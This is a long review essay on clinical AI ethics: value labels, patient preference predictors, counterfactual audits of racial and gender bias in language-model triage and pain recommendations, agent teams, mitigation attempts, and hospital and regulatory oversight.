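In *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI* (NEJM AI, 2026), Isaac Kohane, Susan Wolf of the University of Minnesota and colleagues propose a "Values In the Model" label, similar to a food nutrition label, to inform buyers and users about such priorities. They imagine a 60-year-old man with lower back pain. A system shaped by a hospital that charges for each service recommends a scan, which could rule out rare but serious causes and would also earn the hospital money. An insurer's system recommends waiting and suggests that physical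 therapy could help. Both recommendations are medically defensible, so the man and his doctor could not detect the financial motive by checking whether the advice was medically sound.

The developer would supply part of the label by disclosing whether anyone had trained or instructed the system to take a particular point of view. The rest would come from testing the system on a large library of cases in which values conflict, and comparing its choices with those of patients, clinicians, insurers and others. The label would separate values about money and scarce resources from values about the care of an individual, such as how to weigh risk or quality of life.

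Developers could fairly easily disclose the instructions they give a system, and this would be valuable, but summarising what the system does is harder. Basu found that GPT-5.2 recommended more aggressive treatment in the cardiology case than in the cancer case, and argues that labels must cover each specialty separately. The VALUEPRISM results suggest that a label should also name the system's exact version, and that a figure such as "beneficence 68%" would be too unstable to print. Reporting choices directly would be more useful, for instance how often the system recommended treatment that a competent patient had refused. Even an accurate label would help hospitals more than patients, who can seldom choose which system their hospital buys.

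### Whose values a model should carry

Labeling a model's values leaves open what those values should be. One option is to give every user the same default values, which makes the model easier to test and gives patients in the same position the same advice. Rationing needs a common rule like this, but a common default is harder to defend for personal advice, because a popular model may repeat its priorities to millions of people, while a physician with unusual priorities affects only her own patients, who can seek a second opinion. It is also unclear what the default should be. Copying the pooled physicians would adopt an average that few of them hold, and it would reflect what physicians value rather than what patients value.

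Another answer is to show the user a range of reasonable views. If physicians split 55 to 45 on a case, a model could imitate them by recommending one option 55% of the time, but then two identical patients might get opposite advice by chance. Telling both patients about the split and the reasons on each side would respect them more, though some frightened patients would rather have a recommendation. A hospital could also consult several models with different profiles, but someone would have to choose the models and decide how to combine their answers. A panel drawn from the 12 models in VALUEPRISM would still lean away from autonomy, because all of them do.

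The third answer is to use the patient's own values, which has the strongest claim when the decision mainly affects that patient. Valuing a scarce bed highly does not by itself entitle someone to it. This approach also requires a model that changes its advice when the patient's values call for it, and Basu's results suggest that instructing a model to do so may not be enough. Patients often work out what they want during the conversation, so a model with a strong default could shape the values it is supposed to follow.

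### Predicting what a patient would have wanted

Some patients cannot state their values because they are unconscious or have severe dementia. A relative or other surrogate then usually tries to decide as the patient would have, a standard called substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* cites a systematic review in which surrogates got this wrong in about a third of cases. Being right two times out of three on a yes-or-no question is better than chance, although *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* claims that surrogates do no better than chance. Many surrogates also find the responsibility very stressful.

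In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor to help make treatment decisions for incapacitated patients. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey many people about their background, values and experiences, and about the treatment they would want in various illnesses. A statistical model would then use characteristics such as age, religion and education to estimate what a patient would choose.

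Critics objected that this relies on the wrong kind of evidence. Even if most similar patients would refuse a ventilator, this patient may have had their own reasons to want one. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) responds by proposing a language model trained on material specific to the patient, which could include their social media posts.

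*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* presents a dilemma for the personalised version. If the patient left relevant evidence of their wishes, it seems, people could consult it directly, and if not, the model has nothing reliable to learn from. This dilemma is too simple, because relevant remarks may be scattered through years of messages that no relative could read in time. Even then, the model could find the remarks and show them to the family, who could judge them for themselves. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, still defend prediction, citing surrogates' errors and distress. Ferrario (2025), in *Patient preference predictors revisited*, describes a race to build ever more personalised predictors and asks that they be clinically relevant.

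The evidence that such predictors work is thin. *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?* puts language models' accuracy at about 70% in predicting an average patient's choices, roughly the same as surrogates' accuracy in predicting a particular person's. It then tests GPT-4 on 605 synthetic patients deciding whether to accept a kidney, and *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* uses 50 synthetic cancer patients. A statistical formula generates the synthetic patients and their choices, so these tests show whether a model can recover the formula, which may be much easier than predicting a real person's choices. Dickerson and colleagues came closer to the real task by showing models a few of a person's kidney decisions, but the models still could not recover that person's preferences.

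A predictor may also serve some groups worse than others. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) warns that medical records often contain little about what marginalised patients want. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than White patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, partly because of historical mistrust. A predictor that learned this pattern could wrongly predict that a particular Black patient would want resuscitation.

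*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review finding that about 30% of patients change their wishes about end-of-life care in ways that are hard to predict. This limits how well surrogates, as well as software, can judge what a patient would want. A prediction could still give the family one more piece of evidence, provided that they can see what it is based on and that it never overrides the patient's written instructions. When doctors expect a patient to lose the capacity to decide, they can avoid much of the guesswork by asking about the patient's wishes early and again as the illness progresses.

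## Testing whether language models treat like patients alike

A value profile describes how a model weighs the four principles on average, but not whether it weighs them the same way for every patient. A model could defer to wealthy patients and override poor ones, yet still have an ordinary average weight on autonomy. Auditors usually check for this with a counterfactual test, which puts counterfactual fairness into practice. They give the model the same case twice, changing only the patient's group, and compare the answers.

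### How the test works

The method comes from studies of hiring, in which economists sent employers matching CVs under White-sounding and Black-sounding names. Applied to a language model, it has five steps:

1. The auditor writes or finds a case and removes any mention of the group.
2. The auditor makes copies that differ only in a label, such as "Black" or "White", or in a name that suggests one.
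3. The model answers each copy separately, usually several times.
4. The auditor counts the flips, which are pairs of copies with different answers, and notes which group each flip favours.
5. The auditor also reruns some copies unchanged, to see how often the answer changes anyway. This rate is the noise floor.

In an example from *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026), a 47-year-old man with a history of sudden cardiac arrest comes to an emergency department with a fever two days after a procedure. The model must assign a level on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). Five copies of the same model all assigned level 3 when the patient was White, but three of the five assigned level 2 when he was Black. Because either level is defensible, the difference shows up only when someone compares the two records.

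### What a changed label can and cannot show

Because the copies are otherwise identical, a consistent difference in the model's answers must come from the label. Comparing real Black and White patients can't establish this, since they may also differ in age, illness and much else.

The same feature limits the test, because real patients differ in more than a label, and a system can treat a group badly without using one. The care programme's cost tool did not use race as an input, so it would have passed a counterfactual test despite its bias.

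A model is sometimes right to change its answer when a patient's details change. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) argue that race, language, insurance and housing should not alter a triage level when the symptoms are the same. But they accept that a recent hospital stay, an ambulance crew's advance warning or danger at home may be clinically relevant. Sex can be relevant too, because some causes of abdominal pain occur only in women. So before auditors call a changed answer biased, they have to face the old problem of deciding which differences make two cases unalike.

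Carelessly altered copies of a question can also change a model's answer. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added a sentence about the patient's race and sex to exam questions, and 20.3% of the answers from six models changed. If a question did not open with the patient's age, the added sentence gave the age as 45, even if the case concerned a newborn. They sensibly call the experiment a stress test, not a clean measure of cause and effect.

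### Audits across many groups

In the largest of these audits, from 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine models 32 versions of each of 1,000 emergency cases, half of them real, and collected over 1.7 million outputs on triage, testing, treatment and mental health. According to a summary by Aljohani and colleagues, recommendations differed by race, housing, income and LGBTQIA+ identity in ways that had no medical support. Wang and colleagues report that the models tended to recommend more urgent or more invasive care for marginalised patients. With so many outputs, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, so the size of each difference matters more than its significance.

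*Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025) is a smaller study of digestive complaints by a team that included three of the same researchers. Ten models answered four questions about 100 cases, each in 34 versions. The clearest differences were in referrals for a mental health assessment. The odds of a referral were 63% higher for Black patients described as unhoused than for patients with no label, and 49% higher for patients with low incomes. If 20% of unlabelled patients were referred, 63% higher odds would mean that about 29% of the Black unhoused patients were. The extra referrals carry a risk even if they can be defended on the ground that homeless people have more mental illness. These patients had come about digestive complaints, and a doctor who attributes their symptoms to stress may stop looking for a physical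 cause.

Some audits find differences in how models treat patients, but few that consistently favour one group. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, combined 19 cases with 32 patient profiles and ran each combination 25 times on three Chinese models. Changing the patient's characteristics altered how highly the models ranked the experts' preferred diagnosis in 11 of the 19 cases. Insured patients did better in the two cases where insurance made a difference, but otherwise no group consistently did better or worse.

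### Gender in triage and the noise floor

*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested five models on emergency cases from a Boston hospital. The study made 9,346 pairs of cases by changing the patient's gender and first name, and collected 374,275 answers using four prompts. With the ordinary prompt, the triage level differed between the man and the woman in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs, depending on the model. When the levels differed, two models gave the less urgent one to the woman more often than to the man, DeepSeek-V3.1 by a ratio of 2.15 to 1 and Gemini-3-Flash by 1.34 to 1. In chest pain cases, DeepSeek gave the woman the less urgent level 91 times and the man 10 times.

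The researchers had decided beforehand to attribute flip rates of up to 5% to chance, so they concluded that all five models were systematically sensitive to gender. Their only direct check of chance variation was to rerun 500 cases on Gemini, where 2 of 499 valid pairs (0.4%) changed. That check used a different online service from the main test, and they did not rerun any cases on the other four models.

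The experiment also gives a rough noise floor for every model. One prompt removed the patient's name, age and gender, which should have left the two copies in each pair identical, so any remaining flips are probably noise.

| Model | Flips, ordinary prompt | Flips, identity removed | Women given less urgent level per man, ordinary prompt | Same ratio, identity removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 | 0.99 |
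| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 | 1.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 | 1.00 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Nearly all of Gemini's flips disappeared when the patient's identity was removed, so the label probably caused them. Without an identity, DeepSeek and Mistral flipped about as often as before, and Nemotron flipped more. The comparison isn't exact, because a case without an age may be harder to judge, making the answers less stable. Still, the flip rates of these three models are poor evidence that they react to gender.

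The direction of DeepSeek's flips is much better evidence that gender mattered. With the ordinary prompt, about 765 of its roughly 1,120 flips gave the woman the less urgent level and 355 gave it to the man, a ratio of 2.15. The net disadvantage to women was about 4 in every 100 pairs, considerably smaller than the 12% flip rate. When the patient's identity was removed, the ratio fell to 1.00, as one would expect if gender had caused the imbalance.

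Rerun noise also matters when testing for racial bias. In Wang and colleagues' study, five models answering on their own flipped in 6.2% to 10.6% of comparisons between a Black and a White version. Flip rates can be just as high when the prompt doesn't change. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a separate study in which one clinical agent changed its action in 8.7% of pairs of identical prompts. The rate ranged from 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for caution over controlled drugs. Wang and colleagues did not report how often their models flipped on identical prompts, so their flip rates alone show very little about the effect of race.

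Noise, however, should favour each group about equally often. Of the 110 flips by Llama, one of the five models, 99 gave the Black patient the more urgent level and 11 the White patient. If the flips were independent and equally likely to favour either patient, even a split of 70 to 40 would occur less than 1% of the time. They were not fully independent, because the researchers compared each of their 120 cases 12 times, so as few as nine cases could have produced all 99. But the other four models also favoured the Black patient, by ratios from 2.4:1 to 4.9:1, which makes chance a poor explanation.

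### Race and sex in pain treatment

The pain audit, from November 2026, is the strongest evidence against a general racial or gender bias. Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations, for example running the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning. In six cases of their own and 50 written by a clinician, they presented each patient as a man and a woman of each of four races, and compared each of the others with the White man in the same case. Some versions stated race and sex, and others implied them with a name.

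With 1,386 comparisons, some should look significant by chance. There were 25 that did at the usual 5% level, but none remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. On the clinician's cases, the data also ruled out a difference of more than a quarter of a point on a ten-point pain scale in 237 of 238 comparisons. This is stronger evidence than failing to find a difference, since a small or noisy study can miss a large one.

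The results for opioids are less reassuring. On the same cases, the data ruled out a gap of more than ten percentage points in how often patients were offered an opioid for 229 of 238 comparisons, but ruled out a gap of more than five points for only 170. On the six other cases, differences of about 20 points remained possible. Even a ten-point gap would matter a great deal to people in severe pain, so the audit doesn't show that opioid decisions were equal.

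When Young and Matthews corrected only for the comparisons within each model, six differences remained. In all six, the Black patient received a higher pain rating or was offered opioids more often than the White man. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning turned on offered Black men an opioid about ten percentage points more often than White men.

The recommendations varied far more between models than with the patient's race or sex. A small Llama model recommended the high opioid dose for the White man in 93% of answers, and a copy of Gemma 3 did so in 6%. When another service ran the same Gemma model at higher numerical precision, it did so in 31%. A hospital's choice of software could therefore affect a patient's pain relief more than the patient's race or sex would. A model that recommends the high dose to nearly everyone may also treat patients equally enough to pass a counterfactual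 test and still be dangerous.

### Why the audits disagree

The studies may disagree partly because they tested models of different ages. The 50 pain cases belong to a dataset called Q-Pain, and an earlier audit using it found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated patients differently by race and gender. A later study of GPT-4 and Gemini, based on 40 real cases, found no such differences in pain ratings or opioid treatment. Newer training may have removed the crudest biases, but that can't fully explain the disagreement, because the triage audits found lopsided results in recent models.

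The task probably matters more. In the clinician's pain cases, the medical details explained between 79% and 99% of the variation in pain ratings, which left little for a label to influence. When Young and Matthews first included the patient's own pain rating in a case, the models repeated it in 61% to 100% of answers. A test with such cases would have found no bias because the models were mostly copying the rating instead of assessing the pain. Triage often requires a close call between two levels, where a small influence can change the answer. Decisions about referral for a mental health assessment leave even more room for assumptions about how a patient lives.

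Results also depend on how the auditor signals the patient's group. In the pain audit, when Gemma was given only names, its average pain rating for every other group was slightly higher than for White men. The audit included two White men, Greg Baker and Todd Walsh, and most of the difference came from low ratings for Greg Baker. If he had been the only White man, the audit might have reported a bias in favour of every other group. In the gender audit, changing only the word for the patient's gender made DeepSeek favour men by 1.57 to 1. Gemini favoured men only when the name changed as well, but the researchers ran its separate tests on a different service, which may have made the result less clear.

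Finally, researchers use different standards of proof. Wang and colleagues report averages and directions without testing their statistical significance, while the pain audit corrected for all the comparisons it made. In the pain audit, when race was stated, Black patients got slightly higher pain ratings than White patients in 15 of 17 configurations, by a median of 0.03 points. Both studies found a small lean towards more care for Black patients, and differ mainly in how much weight the researchers give it.

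### Teams of agents

Some developers now have several copies of a model discuss a case before deciding, hoping the copies will correct one another's errors. But if the copies share a bias, discussion may just lead them to agree on it. Wang and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with 120 real emergency cases and five open models.

Each team had five copies of one model. The copies assessed the patient independently, exchanged answers for two rounds, and passed their final answers to another copy that made the team's decision. The researchers tried four ways of communicating: each copy received everyone else's answers, each received answers from two neighbours in a ring, each received only the previous copy's answers in a chain, or a central copy exchanged answers with the rest. The researchers ran every combination three times.

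Black patients got more urgent triage than White patients on average in all 20 combinations of model and arrangement. Their average triage was more urgent in 57 of the 60 runs and equal in the other three. Hispanic and Asian patients also got more urgent triage than White patients in nearly every combination.

| Model | Flips when answering alone | Black patient more urgent : White patient more urgent | Average team gap, in triage levels | Average team gap after a warning about bias |
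|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 10.6% | 127 : 26 | 0.042 | 0.065 |
| MedGemma | 8.1% | 93 : 24 | 0.047 | 0.074 |
| Llama | 7.6% | 99 : 11 | 0.049 | 0.076 |
| Qwen3 | 7.3% | 80 : 25 | 0.050 | 0.061 |
| Phi-4 | 6.2% | 63 : 26 | 0.033 | 0.078 |

The gaps are small, at most 0.069 of a level in any combination. When the Llama agents could all see one another's answers, for example, the team gave the Black patient a more urgent level in 14 of 360 comparisons and the White patient in none, an average gap of 0.039. A small average can still matter in a busy emergency department, because the few patients given a more urgent level move ahead of others in the queue.

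No arrangement was reliably better than the others. The chain produced the largest gap for two models, and a different arrangement did for each of the other three. A team with one agent from each of the five models had a smaller gap, 0.017, but it still favoured Black patients in every run.

In the fever case, the two agents who had put the Black man at level 3 moved to level 2 after seeing their colleagues' answers, which removed the only sign of disagreement. The team's final rating was unanimous, and it was one level apart from the rating that the other team had unanimously given the White man.

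A hospital that checks for bias by reading the agents' explanations could miss a difference that the paired test would find. In another experiment, Qwen3 and Mistral agents had to explain their answers, and the team's decision differed between the Black and White versions in 62 of 720 comparisons. None of the 1,983 explanations behind those decisions mentioned race.

### Attempts to close the gap

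Wang and colleagues first tried to correct the team's final step. In one test they told the agent making the decision to ignore race, and in another they removed every racial term from what it read. Neither change moved the gap by more than about 0.02 of a triage level, and some gaps grew. The race label had already influenced the triage levels chosen by the other agents, and hiding it from the last agent didn't change the five answers that agent received.

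Warning every agent about bias from the start did worse. The gap grew in 17 of the 20 combinations, and Phi-4's average gap more than doubled. The warning may have drawn attention to race or led the agents to overcorrect, but the experiment can't separate these explanations.

Instructions also had mixed results in the gender audit. Telling the models to ignore demographics lowered Gemini's ratio from 1.34 to 1.10 and left DeepSeek's almost unchanged, at 2.12. The flip rate rose from 12.7% to 34.3% for Mistral and from 9.9% to 38.1% for GPT-4.1-Nano. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced agreement with the nurses' triage levels for all five models and made four of them flip more often. A hospital that adds a fairness instruction to its prompt should therefore test whether it helps.

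Wang and colleagues favour showing the team several versions of the patient at once. Four agents read about a White, a Black, a Hispanic and an Asian patient respectively, and the fifth sees no label. When all five could read one another's answers, the gap between the agents who saw the Black and White versions ended up 67% to 94% smaller than the ordinary team's gap. The ring reduced it by 33% to 100%. The chain, where the five views never fully mix, left a gap in two models and widened it in three.

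These percentages measure disagreement within the team, not a difference between two patients' final triage levels. The team makes a single decision after considering every version, so the patient's actual race cannot affect it. But giving all the agents a case with no racial label achieves the same thing with less computation, and it was about as accurate in these tests. Wang and colleagues reply that their method could still work when other details in the notes hint at race. That would be an advantage, but their experiments changed only an explicit label.

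Removing the label at the start therefore works much better than removing it at the end, as long as the label is the only clue. Removing patient details can also discard useful information. In the gender audit, taking out name, age and gender ended DeepSeek's bias against women, but its agreement with the nurses fell from 0.535 to 0.446, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some of this drop probably came from hiding age, which a triage nurse has good reason to consider.

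A developer can also train a model further on the task itself. Aljohani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 117,000 case descriptions with the triage levels that nurses had assigned, plus 245 cases written by experts. They tested it on 352 children's cases by adding one detail at a time, such as race, insurance, housing or how crowded the department was. The triage level changed in 5.27% of tests, down from 16.02% before the extra training, even though both versions had instructions to ignore such details. Both gave identical answers on five reruns, so random variation does not explain the changes.

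A model could achieve a low rate by ignoring everything added to a case, so the researchers also added details that ought to matter. When they wrote that the child was having a seizure, the trained model chose a more urgent level every time, while the original did so in 86% of cases. The training seems to have taught it which details to use. MedGemma 27B, a much larger medical model, changed its answer in 41% of tests, so its size and medical knowledge did not make up for the lack of this training.

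The study compared each case with a version that had no added detail, so a changed answer does not necessarily mean that one group did better than another. Calling the child White changed the trained model's answer in 4.8% of cases, and calling the child Black changed it in 4.3%. The model still chose a less urgent level in 10.5% of cases when the case description included arrival during a busy night or weekend, although a crowded department does not make a child less ill. A model trained to copy nurses may also copy their biases. If nurses have underrated certain children whose notes describe symptoms in a particular way, a test that changes only a label will not reveal it.

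### When the gap favours an undertreated group

The gap in the study of agent teams favours Black patients, whom emergency departments have often kept waiting. Young and Matthews cite research in which African American patients received less urgent triage levels and waited longer than matched White patients. Many people would find it plainly unacceptable if a model had the opposite gap and gave Black patients less urgent care.

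On one view, the gap still breaches impartiality, because care should depend only on patients' needs, whichever group gains. The two patients have the same symptoms and differ only in their label. Triage also sets the order of a queue, so moving one patient forward makes someone else wait who may be just as ill and just as poor. Wang and colleagues add that overly urgent triage can lead to needless tests and admissions, which would harm the patients it appears to favour.

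The opposite answer is that patients with identical records are not always equally ill. The records behind the cost tool understated Black patients' illness, and if triage notes do the same, a more urgent level could be more accurate for them. If nurses also tend to underrate how urgently Black patients need care, a model that slightly overrates it might make the final decision more equal. People who give priority to the worse off could accept such a correction, as could those who think institutions should above all avoid keeping disadvantaged groups down.

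A little evidence supports the second answer. When the models in the study disagreed with the nurses, they chose a less urgent level more often than a more urgent one, and four of the five models gave answers slightly closer to the nurses' levels for the Black versions. But the differences were tiny, only 60 cases had a reference level, and the nurses' judgements may be biased.

The second answer could justify a deliberate correction, but it is a weak defence of this gap, because nobody measured how much Black patients' illness was understated and set the models to make up for it. The extra urgency went to whichever cases were close calls, and the next version of a model could reverse it without anyone noticing. A White patient who waits longer is entitled to a better reason than that the software happened to react to a word. A hospital that wants to correct for undertreatment could instead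 publish the adjustment, explain the evidence for it, and check whether the patients it moves forward are sicker than their notes suggest.

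## Ethics work in design teams, hospitals and regulation

People have to publish an adjustment, defend it and check whom it moves forward. Many ethicists therefore hold that values enter clinical AI mainly through who is on the design team, what a hospital asks before it buys a tool, and what the law requires someone to check, and only secondarily through code. A written principle helps only if someone notices that it applies. The developers of the cost tool could have adopted "treat all patients fairly" as a requirement and still chosen cost as the target if nobody on the team had asked whether spending was a good measure of need. Code still matters, though, because the lung committee's decisions affected nobody until programmers turned them into weights.

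### An ethicist in the development team

*Embedded ethics* (McLennan, Fiske and colleagues, 2022) proposes that ethicists and developers work together from the planning of a medical AI system to its use. Ideally the ethicist belongs to the team, but if there is no money for that, an ethicist employed elsewhere can join its regular meetings. It is not enough for developers to call an ethicist only when they see a problem, because they will miss some. The proposal is modelled on the work of Jeantine Lunshof, an ethicist who spent years inside Harvard's Wyss Institute, a bioengineering centre, where she attended lab meetings, helped draft research protocols and co-wrote papers.

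Willem, Fritzsche and colleagues (2024), in *Embedded Ethics in Practice*, a team that includes most of the original proposers, describe the work at each stage of a project:

1. During design, the ethicist maps who will use the tool or feel its effects, reads the relevant literature and agrees with the team on what the ethicist's job is.
2. During development, the ethicist observes the team, interviews colleagues and future users, checks whether the data represent the intended patients, and takes problems back to the team while it can still change the design.
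3. During evaluation, the ethicist checks what became of those problems and makes sure that publications report the tool's limits.

In a project on brain implants, ethicists found that researchers had not settled what should happen to the devices when a trial ended, including who would maintain them. The ethicists concluded that such trials need exit plans. In a robotics project, nursing students suggested uses for a care robot that the engineers had not thought of. A check of models that look for abnormalities in chest X-rays found that the performance gap between men and women was wider among old patients than among young ones, and that the models served old women particularly badly.

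The same programme also produced the ethical adviser METHAD. Its team decided that a recommendation to treat should depend on the patient's expected quality of life as well as on survival. That is reasonable when deciding whether a treatment suits one patient, but including quality of life in a score that ranks disabled patients against others would be much more controversial. Ethicists bring their own values to a project, and a different ethicist might have advised differently.

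Rigley (2022), in *Embedded ethics*, a commentary on the proposal, argues that if ethicists disagree, a company needs overarching principles to keep their advice consistent, but an ethicist who must apply those principles may become a mere translator of them. McLennan and colleagues ask ethicists to state which ethical theory they are using and why it suits the project. This makes the disagreement visible but doesn't settle whose view prevails. They suggest that the lead developer could have the final word, as a doctor does after consulting a hospital ethicist, or that the team could share the decision. If the developer has the final word, they can overrule the ethicist whenever the advice is expensive. But McLennan and colleagues reject a policing role for the ethicist because they think it would discourage open conversation, and an ethicist with a veto might indeed hear about fewer problems.

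Nobody seems to have measured whether embedding ethicists in design teams produces better tools. Willem and colleagues draw on their own experience of seven projects and report problems found, workshops held, papers written and, in one case, a model card, a short document that states what a model is for and how well it performs. They did not compare these projects with similar ones that had no ethicist. *Ethical Design of Data-Driven Decision Support Tools for Improving Cancer Care* describes an embedded ethics review of a European cancer project. The review's main stated aim was to make researchers aware of the ethical issues in their work and give them a shared vocabulary. That awareness is useful, but a team can know about a problem and still leave it in the product. The practice is also expensive. Willem and colleagues recommend at least one full-time post for the whole project, and admit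 that many teams cannot afford it.

### What developers learn about ethics

*Ethical Knowledge, Challenges, and Institutional Strategies Among Medical AI Developers and Researchers* (Fantus, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports on two focus groups with 13 people who build medical AI at five US academic institutions. Most had learned about ethics informally, from papers, seminars, supervisors or social media. One had studied ethics at medical school but did not consider it in machine learning research until journal reviewers raised it, after the model had been built. Participants worried about unrepresentative data, about reusing patients' records without clear consent, and about colleagues who cared only about accuracy. They asked for checklists, clearer guidelines, research ethics boards with AI expertise, and bioethicists on their teams.

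The study is small, and seven of the 13 participants were students or research assistants, who have little say over a project's purpose. But a larger survey of developers in Asia and the UK, by a team from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, had similar findings. According to HLTH (2026), the developers accepted much of the responsibility for meeting standards but found compliance complex and slow. In MedTech Spectrum's *NTU Study Finds Medical AI Developers Lack Regulatory Awareness*, Wilson Goh, who co-led the work, called the gaps in their regulatory awareness "concerning".

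Published research shows a similar gap between knowing about ethics and acting on it. Ihaddouchen, Buijsman and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible artificial intelligence in healthcare*, reviewed 673 papers on hospital AI against six principles from the World Health Organization. Only 44 of the papers developed a particular application, and the reviewers concluded that these acknowledged ethical principles but rarely put them into practice. Of the 44, 21 discussed transparency in depth, 16 equity, 12 autonomy, five well-being and safety, three responsibility, and none sustainability.

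These counts don't show how many teams changed their software. The reviewers rated a discussion as "in depth" if it gave extended reasoning or examples, or if the study used the principle in its methods, so a thoughtful paragraph and a redesigned model could get the same rating. One model for predicting deaths in intensive care did build in its principle, by displaying how much each factor mattered over time. But the review included only papers that mentioned ethics, so ordinary development papers probably do worse. Its search ended in December 2023, and none of the 44 applications had moved from testing into routine care. What happens to a tool after testing depends largely on the hospital.

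### A hospital's checks, from purchase to withdrawal

In *The Ethics of Integration*, a 2026 editorial in the American Journal of Bioethics, Yiadom argues that evaluators should examine both the algorithm and how AI changes the way a hospital makes decisions. A sepsis alarm that works well in testing may do little good on a ward where nobody has time to answer it, so a hospital has to do some checking of its own, even if the vendor has been careful.

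A hospital has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract. Runquist offers US health systems a checklist for auditing equity before a purchase and sample contract clauses. A buyer should at least ask what the model predicts, which patients its developers trained and tested it on, and how it performed in each group. A label stating the values built into the model would also help. The contract should let the hospital test the tool on its own patients and end the agreement if results are poor, and it should require the vendor to give notice before changing the model.

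The hospital next validates the tool locally by running it on its own records, or silently alongside normal care, and comparing the predictions with what happened to patients in each group. This is slow for small groups. If 24 patients a year from one minority develop sepsis at a hospital, and the tool flags about three-quarters of them, the hospital would need about 290 cases, or 12 years of records, to estimate the tool's sensitivity for that group to within five percentage points. The vendor would have replaced the model long before then. Hospitals can get an answer sooner by pooling their results, but they learn less about their own wards.

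Somebody must then approve or reject the tool. *An Acceptance Criteria Framework for Determining the Implementation Fit* describes a review for this purpose called FURM, for "fair, useful, and reliable" models, which researchers at Stanford developed. Reviewers ask what the tool is for and why the hospital needs it, then how it will fit into the work, and finally what effect it will have, before deciding whether to go ahead. *An Acceptance Criteria Framework* objects that FURM includes no specific performance test that a tool must pass. A pass mark set before the committee sees the data would make it harder for enthusiastic members to excuse a weak result. Choosing the mark is still a value judgement, because a tool can meet a mark for overall sensitivity while missing many cases in a small group of patients, unless the committee also sets a minimum for every group.

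After approval, the hospital has to keep monitoring the tool, because patients, equipment and treatments change. A tool can appear less accurate because it helps prevent illness. If it flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would have developed sepsis, and early antibiotics prevent 15 of those cases, only 25 warnings will look correct in the records. If doctors respond faster to warnings about one group, the tool may appear least accurate for the patients it helps most. The hospital should therefore record what staff did after each warning as well as the outcome.

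Withdrawing an AI tool is simple if it is bad for everyone, but a tool may fail only one group of patients. If the hospital switches it off only for that group, those patients return to their previous care while others keep the benefit. Switching it off for everyone is levelling down, because others lose the benefit and the group gains nothing. The exception is when the tool was taking something from that group, such as places in a programme. It is usually better to stop using the tool where it does harm and set a deadline for repairing it. Someone must have the authority to stop it, and the hospital must have written down in advance what would justify doing so.

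### How many hospitals run the checks

Chang and colleagues analysed US government data on hospitals in 2024. Among hospitals with predictive AI, 82% reported testing models for accuracy, 74% reported testing them for bias, and 79% reported evaluating or monitoring them after introducing them. Nong and colleagues (Health Affairs, 2025) analysed the previous year's survey, counting only tests on a hospital's own data, and found lower figures of 61% for accuracy and 44% for bias. The difference may partly reflect progress and partly the different ways of counting. Neither survey shows how good the tests were or whether a bad result ever led a hospital to reject or stop using a tool.

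In the 2023 data, hospitals with high operating margins, those that belonged to larger systems and those that built their own models were more likely to test locally. Patients at a poor independent hospital may get the same commercial software as patients elsewhere, with less chance that anyone has checked it on people like them. That is unfair to them even if the software itself is fair. Runquist proposes a tiered approach for small hospitals and for safety-net systems, which treat many poor and uninsured patients. Shared testing would help these hospitals more than another checklist, because they already know what to ask but lack the staff and cases to find the answers.

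### US law

A 2024 rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars hospitals, doctors and other health providers that receive federal money from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", which include paper formulas as well as AI. Since May 2025, these providers, rather than the tools' vendors, have also had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk that using them leads to discrimination.

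The rule does not ban race as an input. It treats a patient's group as something a provider needs a good reason to use, which is close to the demand that a system ignore group membership unless the difference is relevant. However, the duty to search would miss a tool like the one that predicted costs. The general ban on discrimination might still apply, but it gives staff little help in finding the problem.

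A separate federal rule required developers of certified health record software to give users information about the predictive tools they supply, including how they had tested them for validity and fairness. The rule assumes that people should be able to see and question the reasons behind a decision, and it leaves them to decide what is fair. In December 2025 the health department proposed dropping these "model card" requirements, and in November 2026 Runquist described federal requirements as being narrowed. Hospitals would then depend more on their contracts to make vendors disclose this information. They would also find it harder to meet the anti-discrimination duty, because they can hardly search for inputs that vendors will not disclose.

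### European and British law

EU law puts more of the work on manufacturers. *The ethical and regulatory framework of medical artificial intelligence* (Parchmann, Orzechowski and colleagues, 2026) examines the rules for AI that reads medical images. Device law already requires manufacturers to evaluate these products clinically and monitor them once they are on the market. The EU AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. These include medical devices containing AI that an outside body must assess, a requirement that covers most diagnostic software. Manufacturers will have to manage risks, use suitably representative data, look for biases that could harm people's health or lead to discrimination, and disclose the system's accuracy. Hospitals will have to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works.

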